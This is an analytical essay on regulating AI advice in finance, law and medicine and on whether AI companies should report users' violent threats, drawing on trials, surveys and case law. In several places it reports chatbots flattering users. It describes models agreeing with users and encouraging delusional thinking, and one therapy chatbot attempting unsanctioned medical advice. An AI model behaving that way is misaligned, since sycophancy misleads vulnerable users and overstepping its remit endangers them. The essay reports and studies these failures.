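This puts the burden on the companies that accepted regulation. Era must keep records and face examiners, while a competitor that gives the same advice under a disclaimer avoids that expense unless the SEC objects. The SEC is also less able to object than it used to be. It recently lost nearly a fifth of its full-time staff, and its enforcement actions of all kinds fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

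### Tax preparers and Loving v. IRS

Not all financial help requires a license. In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued rules requiring paid tax preparers to pass an exam and take courses every year. It relied on an 1884 law about people who represent others before the Treasury. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that filling in someone's return is not representing them, so the IRS had no power to impose the rules.

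Accountants and lawyers are licensed by their professions, but most other paid tax preparers need only an identification number from the IRS. California, Oregon and a few other states have set further requirements. Elsewhere, a chatbot that works out a user's deductions is doing work that an untrained person could lawfully do for pay. Human preparers may also do this work badly. In 2014, federal investigators posed as taxpayers at 19 preparers' offices, and only two calculated the correct refund.

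Whether software needs permission to do a kind of work depends heavily on whether lawmakers ever restricted which people could do it. A company can still have commercial reasons to involve a human. OpenAI plans to let users who ask about the tax on a stock sale book a session with a tax expert through the software company Intuit.

### Targeted support in Britain

British law also authorizes firms, but it used to leave them little room to offer anything between general guidance and a full personal recommendation. Personal recommendations are expensive because the adviser must assess the client's circumstances. Only about 9 percent of British adults paid for or received regulated advice in the year to May 2024. Since April 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority has let firms with a new permission offer "targeted support" on pensions and investments.

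A firm first defines a group of similar customers, such as people who have kept large savings in cash for years and have no costly debts. It then develops a suggestion that suits the group and offers it to customers who fit. It must make clear that it has not assessed everything about them. Customers who think the firm treated them badly can complain to an ombudsman, who can order compensation without a lawsuit.

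These rules suit software with prepared answers better than they suit a language model that composes new advice for each user. A firm could still use a chatbot to ask the questions and match the customer to a group, as long as the suggestion came from the approved list.

A legal regulator could try something similar for tenants who have received a first eviction notice and owe no rent. Many of them need much the same advice, and few can afford a lawyer. This approach would be riskier in medicine, where a schedule for cutting a benzodiazepine dose may suit most patients but be dangerous for one with a history of seizures.

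### Could law and medicine copy firm registration?

Under such a system, a company whose chatbot gave personal legal or medical advice would have to register, name someone responsible for compliance, keep records for examiners, and owe its users duties of care and loyalty. Nobody would have to decide whether software can be a person. The duty of loyalty would also address one worry behind the therapy bans, since a company that tuned its chatbot to keep lonely users coming back would be doing something close to what the SEC accused Schwab of.

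Legal and medical chatbots would be hard to regulate the way investment advice is regulated. Most states bar nonlawyers from owning law firms, and many bar ordinary corporations from practicing medicine, to keep investors from interfering with professional judgment. Investment advice never had such a rule. States can change their rules, as Arizona has for law firms, but professional bodies tend to resist. Large investment advisers also register just once, with the SEC, under the federal Advisers Act. A legal or medical chatbot might have to register in fifty states unless Congress intervened or the states agreed to recognize one another's decisions.

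Registration would also do little to keep bad advice from reaching people. Financial regulation relies mostly on disclosure and later enforcement, and the usual loss is money, which a court can order a firm to pay back. Repayment cannot undo a fatal seizure, so a medical version would need tests before release, as the proposals for clinical licenses would require.

It would also need stronger remedies. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients suing under the Advisers Act can cancel the contract and recover their fees but cannot get damages. A ChatGPT subscriber might therefore recover only a $20 fee under the Act, though clients may also have claims under state law.

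A state would still have to distinguish information from advice, because it could not make every website that mentions medicine register. But the distinction would matter less. A company whose service falls under the ban in Illinois's therapy law has to stop, while one that falls under the Advisers Act can register and continue. A court unsure whether an answer was personal could therefore rule that it was personal without taking the service away from all its users.

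I think the duties are worth copying in legal services, where access is poor and many mistakes can be repaired, but are only part of what medicine needs. They would also need a regulator willing to apply them to companies that say they don't give advice. The SEC has not yet shown that it is willing to do this with general-purpose chatbots.

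## How good AI advice is, and what oversight and disclaimers add

The four views on licensing rest partly on different guesses about how good AI advice is and different ideas of what to compare it with. Supporters of the therapy bans usually compare a chatbot with a good therapist, while people who stress access compare it with getting no help. Both groups can be right, so a study is most useful for the comparison it made, and few studies make more than one. Findings also go out of date quickly, because companies have often replaced a model by the time researchers publish.

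### Therapy chatbots

ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports on a 2026 trial that compared Kai, a mental health chatbot, with group therapy and a waiting list among 995 university students with psychological distress. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen by 2.17 points more with the chatbot than with group therapy, and by 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Results for depression were similar.

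Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety was almost the same size as its advantage over the waiting list, so students in group therapy did no better than students who were still waiting. This makes the trial poor evidence that Kai matches or beats therapy that works, though it is still good evidence that Kai reduces anxiety.

Kai, the chatbot the students used, alerts a human support team, on call at all hours, when it detects acute distress, according to a 2026 news release on EurekAlert!. The researchers say that AI is no substitute for human treatment, especially for complex conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) reports that students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot improved more. This is slight evidence against the claim that therapy needs a human relationship, although feeling better may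 have made students like the chatbot more.

Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth had earlier tested a chatbot called Therabot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) covers 210 adults who had depression or generalized anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot and the rest joined a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms improved significantly and that users said they could trust the software about as much as a mental health professional. Among users diagnosed with depression, symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a therapist, so it shows only that Therabot was better than waiting.

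Therabot also had human staff who could intervene. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post from a company that sells its own product, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over users' suicidal thoughts and 13 times because the chatbot had tried to give medical advice.

Both trials support critics of the Illinois therapy act, because they suggest that a ban can block something useful. They more strongly support exceptions like those in Vermont and Rhode Island, since both chatbots operated under supervision. Neither trial provides much evidence about people who confide in ChatGPT without supervision.

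Critics also warn that bans push people from specialized apps to worse general-purpose chatbots. Kuta and colleagues (2026) tested part of that argument by comparing a therapy chatbot with a general one. Users of the therapy chatbot did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but the differences were not statistically significant. The trial was too small to show that the two kinds of chatbot are equally good, but it does not support the critics' argument, which assumes that the specialized product is clearly better.

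Other researchers rate the conversation instead of the patient's recovery. Limbic, which sells software that adds clinical reasoning to language models, had 227 people do live sessions with a licensed cognitive behavioral therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. According to Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, its system can "reach and exceed the highest levels of therapeutic performance." The blind rating is a strength, and few studies compare AI with licensed therapists. But a therapist can conduct a session correctly without the patient getting better, and Limbic has a financial interest in the result.

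*MentalHospital* (2026) reports less favorable results for AI. It had 12 models, 8 experts and 14 medical trainees interview simulated psychiatric patients. On objective measures of clinical competence, the experts scored an average of 37 percentage points higher than the strongest specialized medical model, and the trainees scored 27 points higher. The best models did better than the experts on expressed empathy (2.16 to 1.22) and appropriateness of treatment, but the experts were better at conducting the interview.

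Expressing empathy was one of the models' strengths, although Mario Treto, a supporter of the bans, had listed empathy among the things AI cannot replicate. The experts, however, may have seen little point in comforting a simulated patient. The finding about interviews supports Joy Alafia's worry that software misses what a client leaves unsaid.

The best-known evidence of danger comes from an older study, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore and colleagues, 2025). Moore and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o with prompts that included the message about New York bridges. The models expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, probably because they tend to agree with users. Larger and newer models had the same problems at the time. OpenAI has since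 replaced GPT-4o, so the results are a poor guide to how often today's chatbots fail. Moore and colleagues also argue that a therapeutic bond requires human characteristics, such as having an identity and something at stake, an objection that newer models will not resolve.

### When patients ask a chatbot

A model can contain a lot of medical knowledge and still be little use to a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

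When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

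The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Models named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at keeping the right ones. Two users described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to go to the emergency room and the other to lie down in a dark room.

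All three models are now old. A newer model that asks better questions could fix much of the first problem, but it would help less with people who ignore a correct suggestion.

This study weakens the access argument for medicine, because the control group did roughly what people without a doctor would otherwise do, and the chatbots helped no more than a search engine. It also weakens the case for licensing medical AI through exams. Bean and colleagues found that a model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. Tests with simulated patients were not much better, because the models did better with them than with real users. Even a very large exam could miss this kind of failure, so a licensing board would need trials with ordinary users.

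The format of a test can affect the results as much as the model does. In a study published in February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on 60 written cases in 16 versions each. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of true emergencies and too much in 65 percent of non-urgent cases. Mount Sinai, where some of Ramaswamy's co-authors are researchers, publicized the results in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

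The figure for emergencies is weaker evidence than it sounds. It comes from just four cases of asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, on which the chatbot fell short in 33 of 64 responses. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, also point out that the chatbot had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to several models 25 times with lettered choices and 25 times with free answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency room when it had to pick a letter, but always recommended emergency care when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

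Free-text answers did not always score better. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original four emergencies through six models, the advice was not urgent enough 17 percent of the time with the original prompt and 50 percent of the time when the models answered a patient-style message in their own words. All the free-text failures were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring grouped with waiting 24 to 48 hours. That grouping has some basis, because same-day care can still be too late for a bad asthma attack, but it is a much smaller error than telling someone to wait a day or two. Across all 60 cases, the six models gave an acceptable answer to the original prompts 82 percent of the time. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, and developers have since released newer models.

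A regulator that set a pass mark for medical AI would have to decide which of these formats to use. It should probably use several and worry most about models whose answers change from one format to another.

Some press reports give an error rate for AI advice with nothing to compare it to. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, by the physician Houston (2026), reports that a fifth of the answers in a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic." That rate would be alarming in a doctor, but it is harder to interpret for a chatbot without knowing how often websites or relatives would have been just as wrong.

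### People who sue without a lawyer

Kalish writes that two recent studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers, but neither study's main figure is quite that. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a commercial AI detector on 200 federal complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged 18.0 percent of those from early 2026, but the sample included complaints written by lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only self-represented people and measured signs of AI writing such as uniform sentence lengths and typical AI vocabulary. After subtracting the share that the same method flagged before ChatGPT existed, he got 13.9 percent of complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, or 9.8 percent of all complaints including form complaints.

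Self-representation has grown. Cohen-Sasson found that people without lawyers brought 11.3 percent of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, before ChatGPT and 16.9 percent afterward. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that other things changed too, such as weaker federal enforcement, which leaves people to bring their own cases. It also criticizes Shah and Levy's detector for being proprietary. The first objection is fair, and neither study claims to prove that AI caused the rise. The second is less convincing, since the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period.

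The evidence on whether AI helps these people win is discouraging. Cohen-Sasson compared flagged and unflagged complaints in civil rights cases and a mix of other federal statutory cases. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others, even though the flagged ones had more legal citations. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4 percent, against 8.4 percent for the rest. That difference is not statistically significant, since the 6.4 percent represents only about three wins in 47 cases. Many recent cases are also still pending.

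Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may produce citations when a judge needs a plausible account of the facts. It may also lead people to bring weaker cases to court, partly because a chatbot that agrees with its user makes a bad claim seem strong. Nippon Life's account of Graciela Dela Torre fits the second explanation closely.

Shah and Levy instead compared outcomes before and after AI, and found little change. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before and 63 percent after. The share that settled rose from about 20 to 23 percent. Because there were many more cases, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter. A settlement can be worth very little, but some of these people would probably have gotten nothing without suing. The access argument still applies to them, even if AI-drafted complaints do worse on average.

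Self-represented litigation with AI also burdens other people. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry takes someone's time, and the opponent may have to pay a lawyer to answer, as Nippon Life did. The gains don't seem to go mainly to the poorest, since Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

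Both studies cover federal courts, but most debt and eviction cases are in state courts, so these figures are not evidence about the New Yorkers who lose debt cases by default.

### Questions about money

The evidence on financial advice is thinner. In November 2025, the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 consumer questions about money, law, health and other matters. Its experts' scores ranged from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity, and ChatGPT scored 64 percent. One question asked how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in a tax-free savings account, deliberately overstating the legal limit of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

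Companies have since updated all six tools, and 40 questions across several subjects are too few to support strong conclusions about investment advice. A qualified adviser should have caught the error, but an ordinary one might not have, given how badly American tax preparers did when federal investigators tested them. The result gives some support to registration, because a registered firm would be accountable for a tool that gets a basic limit wrong.

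### Do people heed disclaimers?

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that about 26 percent of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, but under 1 percent did in 2025. Companies still put warnings in their terms of use, where few people read them.

Users don't often check a chatbot's advice on their own. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 19.4 percent of the chatbot users had checked the advice against another source, and 48.4 percent had followed it. Both figures were lower than for search engines and health websites, so people seemed slightly more wary of acting on a chatbot's advice even though they checked it less. The sample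 is small, and the survey did not test whether a warning would have changed what users did.

Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *Objection Overruled!*, an experiment that showed people legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. When the advice had no label, people were more willing to act on the model's. Labelling the source removed that preference, which gives some support to Utah's disclosure rule and to title laws in general. But people who knew that a machine had written the advice were still about as willing to act on it as on a lawyer's.

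A disclaimer also can't give people knowledge they lack. The participants in Bean and colleagues' study knew they were using AI and still could not pick out its correct suggestions. This is a problem for the second view, which relies on honest labels. A specific instruction, such as "go to the emergency room if the headache came on suddenly," would probably help more than a general reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor, but it would also look more like medical advice.

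### Do professionals catch AI's mistakes?

The first and fourth views both depend on license holders to catch errors, but research gives reasons to doubt that they reliably will. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from GPT-4o available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who saw the unaltered recommendations. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

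Professionals can also reject good advice. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did best. A doctor who accepts some bad advice and overrules some good advice might not make the result more accurate. A licensing board could still discipline the doctor, so this evidence weakens the safety argument for human oversight more than the accountability argument.

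Supervisors may also lose skill. After Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28 to 22 percent (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The study was not randomized, and other changes at the clinics might explain some of the drop.

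Close supervision went better in a clinic where Google tested a chatbot that takes patients' medical histories. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched all 98 conversations and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The study suggests that the chatbot is fairly safe with a doctor watching. But a doctor who has to watch the whole conversation saves little time, and 98 conversations are too few to reliably reveal a dangerous error that happens once in a thousand.

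The most promising results come from having AI check the professional, rather than the other way around. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians a tool based on GPT-4o that reviewed their notes and decisions during each visit. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for advice they could ignore, and red for advice they had to read before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool.

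In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Employees of OpenAI and Penda helped write the study. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, so the tool might help an experienced doctor less. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits.

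These results favor the first view most, because the clinician stayed in charge and did better work. But they don't support a rule as strict as Illinois's, which forbids therapists to use AI to detect a client's emotions or mental state, even as a second opinion.

It probably matters whether the clinician or the AI makes a judgment first. At Penda, clinicians made up their own minds before the software commented. In Utah's prescription pilots, the AI goes first, which is closer to the experiment in Pakistan. The high agreement rate in Utah may mean that the AI is very good, or that the physicians are deferring to it. A regulator could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients, and counting how many the physicians catch.

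## Should AI companies have to warn of a user's threats?

Some chatbot users will write that they want to hurt someone. In most states, a therapist whose client threatened a neighbor would have to act. An AI company often doesn't know about such a threat, because usually no employee reads the conversation.

Companies do look for threats, though. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT to plan the attack. OpenAI then created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Software assesses users' activity and alerts investigators when someone seems to be becoming more dangerous. In June 2025 it flagged a Canadian user. OpenAI banned the user's account but didn't tell the police, because the company saw no credible, imminent plan. Eight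 months later that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

American law already lets companies report some threats. A 1986 federal statute generally stops communications providers from giving users' messages to the government without a court's involvement, but it makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It is unclear whether the statute covers chats with a company's own software. If it doesn't, companies have more freedom to report. OpenAI is therefore in much the same position as a therapist in a state that allows therapists to report threats but doesn't require it.

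### The case for a duty

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would turn that permission into a duty. She argues that Tarasoff holds people responsible when they have special knowledge of a danger from someone in their charge, and that courts could extend this to AI companies. Many of these companies already flag dangerous chats, so a duty could begin without new surveillance. She would start with a duty that applies only after software has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case. In Fortune (2026), she suggested limiting it at first to the most serious and credible threats.

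Lior also argues that an AI company gives up less by warning than a therapist, who has to break a professional promise of secrecy. This is the weakest part of her case because it uses poor privacy protection as a reason to reduce privacy further. Ryan Calo, co-director of a technology policy lab at the University of Washington, offers a better argument. He was asked whether AI chats should have a therapist's confidentiality, and replied that even this would not necessarily cover pending harm, according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). On that view, a company could owe users strong confidentiality and still have to report a serious threat.

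Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants the police to decide which threats are credible. He told the Times that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might make its technology look bad, such as a chat in which the model supplied useful details about a mass shooting. OpenAI said it was cautious because a police interrogation can distress someone who meant no harm. Both reasons could be true, and an outsider cannot tell which one explains a particular decision.

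### Missing context and private conversations

Diab, a Canadian law professor, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that AI companies know too little to predict violence. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels, play violent games with them and vent about their lives. Clinicians who assess a threat also consider the person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, but a company has only the chat. Diab points out that police already knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's mental health crises and about guns in the home.

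That example also supports reporting, because only a report could have combined what OpenAI's user wrote with the context the police had. Diab's argument is a good reason not to let a company decide that someone is dangerous, but a weaker reason to let it leave a worrying chat unreported.

He and others also worry about the volume of reports. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told the Times that police can do little with reports that aren't timely, relevant and actionable. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She is open, though, to a narrow law covering serious threats even when they aren't imminent. She also thinks a legal minimum might differ little from the policy OpenAI says it already had. Such a law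 probably would not have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist objects to the monitoring itself. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, he compares a chat to an email or a text message, since normally only the user and the provider see it. Canada's Online Harms Act, a bill that lapsed in 2025, exempted private messages and did not generally require platforms to search for harmful content. Geist thinks a duty to find dangerous chats would abandon both safeguards.

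Users who expect to be reported to the police may also avoid confiding in chatbots. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* notes that fear of unwanted intervention already keeps some people from calling crisis lines, even though the national 988 line treats the police as a last resort. Losing a chatbot conversation matters most if it would have calmed the user down.

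### Requiring a policy instead of a report

Some proposals would regulate how companies handle threats without requiring them to report every one. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* recommends that chatbot providers maintain, disclose and follow a policy on violence. Providers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats to the authorities after human review. They would have discretion over chats that are worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct users in crisis to the 988 crisis line. They would have no general duty to monitor.

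Geist also favors a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* proposes adding mandatory risk assessments and an independent regulator. It warns that a law focused on reporting would neglect how companies design chatbots.

A disclosure rule would let regulators punish a company that promised to refer imminent threats and then ignored one. But a company could comply by publishing a weak policy and following it, so the law would need to set a minimum. The minimum in the NYU proposal would have left the Tumbler Ridge decision to OpenAI, which had concluded that no attack was imminent. Laidlaw's broader threshold might have covered the case, but would also have led to more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone.

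A California bill proposed requiring companion chatbots to respond to a user's credible statement about harming themselves or others with a warning and a referral to the 988 crisis line, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop until a human moderator had reviewed the case and documented what to do, but a report to the police would not be automatic.

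### How well Tarasoff fits

Some elements of the duty in Tarasoff fit an AI company much better once an employee has read the chat. Before that, the company has only the output of a classifier, software that sorts chats by how dangerous they seem.

| Element | A reviewer has read the chat | Only a classifier has flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Special relationship | Disputed | Disputed |
| Knowledge of the threat | Fits | Weak, unless flags accumulate |
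| Identifiable victim | Fits some cases | Usually unclear |
| Professional judgment | Depends on the reviewer's training | Missing |
| Means of protection | Fits | Fits only for mild, automatic steps |

Human review of chats does not by itself create the special relationship that a duty to warn requires. In Tarasoff, the therapists owed a duty because they were treating Poddar, while the campus police, who also knew about the danger, owed none. An OpenAI investigator who reads a stranger's chat looks more like those officers than like a therapist. Lior's argument from special knowledge therefore needs further support, such as the user's reliance on the chatbot or the company's control over the account. The rule would apply more easily to a company that sells its chatbot as a therapist than to one that sells a general assistant.

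In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, Eugene Volokh, a law professor skeptical of Tarasoff itself, accepts that a court could plausibly apply the duty to an AI therapy app. But he asks where the duty would stop, and whether cars would then have to report drivers who seem drunk and smart speakers would have to report people who ask suspicious questions. He also distinguishes failing to prevent harm from helping to cause it. Tort law has long required people to take reasonable care not to help someone do harm, even without a special relationship. If a chatbot tells a user how to set off an explosive, victims may therefore have a claim that doesn't depend on Tarasoff.

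A company's knowledge of a threat is easier to establish. Courts usually treat what an employee learns at work as known to the company, so if a reviewer reads a threat, the company has actual knowledge of it. Because Tarasoff also covers therapists who should have recognized the danger, a victim could argue that a company should have read a chat its software had flagged. One flag is weak evidence if most flags are wrong, but the argument is stronger when a user is flagged repeatedly. According to a pending suit, Google's system flagged one user 38 times in five weeks.

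Many threats in chats have no identifiable victim. If a user writes about shooting people at "a school", the company can't tell from that whom to warn. Even the neighbor in the opening example can be identified only if someone works out where the user lives. A reviewer can sometimes do that from the chat or the account. The reviewer can also tell the police, even when there is no specific person to warn.

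Tarasoff held therapists to the ordinary skill of their profession, but no profession sets standards for people who review chats. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, told the Times that his team checks where a user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem able to carry out the threat. Several members, including Zadig, have worked in law enforcement. A jury could judge such a team by its own methods. With a classifier, a jury could sensibly ask only whether the company had designed and tested it with care, not whether it had used professional judgment.

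Therapists can change the treatment, seek to have a patient hospitalized, or warn someone. A company can restrict an account, contact a person the user has named for emergencies, or call the police. The software itself can take milder steps, such as refusing to help or suggesting a crisis line. Firstpost (2026) describes a tool under development in New Zealand that would direct ChatGPT users who show signs of violent extremism to support instead of just cutting them off. A wrong referral to a counselor harms a user far less than a wrong report to the police, so a referral needs less evidence.

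### Why most alarms would be false

A simple calculation shows why human review matters. Suppose a service has 1 billion users, of whom 100 are planning a killing. Its filter catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Reviewers then clear 99 percent of the false alarms and keep 90 percent of the true ones.

| | Planning a killing | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
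| All users | 100 | About 1 billion |
| Flagged by the filter | 99 | About 1 million |
| Still suspected after review | About 89 | About 10,000 |

The filter is far more accurate than anyone should expect, yet only about one flag in 10,000 is right, so sending every flag to the police would be useless. After review, fewer than one report in 100 concerns a real plan, and the service still misses 11 of the 100 planners.

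At ten minutes a chat, a million reviews would take about 83 full-time employees a year, which a company of that size could afford. Ten thousand reports a year, spread across many countries, should also be manageable for police. The greater harm would be to the 10,000 people whom police might question, or search for guns, because they wrote a short story or vented on a bad evening.

But the calculation assumes that the filter checks each user only once. If it made new mistakes at the same rate every week, it would produce about 52 million false alarms a year, and reviewers would forward more than 500,000 of them, while the number of real planners would still be 100. Reviewers might also grow careless after thousands of false alarms in a row. Lawmakers would need companies' actual error rates before choosing a sensible threshold, which is a good reason to require disclosure first.

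New York's SAFE Act, passed in 2013, requires mental health providers to report people "likely" to engage in harm. The medical news site MDedge reports that about 75,000 people ended up in the resulting database. Most of them would probably never have killed anyone. The figure shows how many reports a vague threshold can produce, even when clinicians have met the person, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the law prevented.

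A narrower duty produced far fewer reports in an earlier study of California therapists. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* examined 229 notifications from 1987 to 1989. Half came from psychiatric hospitals and 22 percent from crisis clinics. Staff there could usually question the patient in person, which an investigator at an AI company normally cannot do.

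### Did the duty save lives?

The best-known statistical study of Tarasoff laws, Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014), suggests that mandatory duties to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 percent. Because states adopted different rules at different times, Edwards could compare how homicide changed where the law changed and where it did not. He used a fixed-effects model to remove lasting differences between states. He attributes the increase to some patients avoiding treatment that would have prevented violence, because they know the therapist may report them.

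Edwards reports that the result held up under other versions of the model and under tests designed to expose a false effect. But there are good reasons to doubt its size. States adopted many of these laws in the 1980s and 1990s, when homicide rose and fell sharply for other reasons, such as the crack trade. If one of those causes hit some states harder just as their laws changed, the model cannot separate its effect from the law's. Researchers also disagree about which states have a mandatory duty, as the competing counts show, and reclassifying a few states could change the estimate.

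A 5 percent rise in all homicides also seems like a lot to blame on missed therapy. Surveys have attributed only about 4 percent of American violence to serious mental illness, though many people without a serious illness also see therapists. An early draft put the increase at about 9 percent and suggested a second cause, that therapists avoid the riskiest patients, according to Behar (2010), in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*.

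The study therefore gives reason to worry that a duty to warn can backfire, but it doesn't reliably measure how often that happens. Its relevance to AI depends on whether talking to a chatbot makes users less likely to become violent. If it doesn't, scaring a dangerous user away loses little except the chance to detect the plan. If it does, the loss could resemble the one Edwards describes. AI companies could also copy the cautious therapists by banning anyone who mentions violence, which would protect the companies more than the public.

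### Child abuse images and suspicious payments

Legislators can create a reporting duty without finding a special relationship. Federal law already requires online providers, including AI companies, to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it. Marple said this material was mainly what OpenAI's investigators reported to law enforcement when he worked there. But an abuse image is usually illegal in itself, and software can match many images to files investigators already identified. Recognizing a threat takes interpretation, and writing about violence is usually legal.

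Marple prefers to compare AI companies with banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. Banks don't have to prove a crime, and the law protects them from customers' lawsuits over the reports. These rules encourage banks to report too much, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In Canada, a financial intelligence agency examines banks' reports before deciding what to give the police. A similar agency with trained threat assessors could screen reports from AI companies. Diab agrees that this might reduce over-reporting, but objects that the assessors would still depend on automated scans of private chats.

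Banks must monitor transactions, while the child abuse law requires providers to report what they find but expressly does not require them to search. That difference matters under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government but not by private companies. Zadig warned that a mandate could turn companies into government agents and their investigations into unconstitutional searches, which might let a defendant keep the evidence out of court. Courts have mostly rejected that argument in child abuse material cases because the providers chose to search. Banks can monitor under a mandate partly because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no protected privacy interest in their bank records, but judges may not treat intimate conversations the same way.

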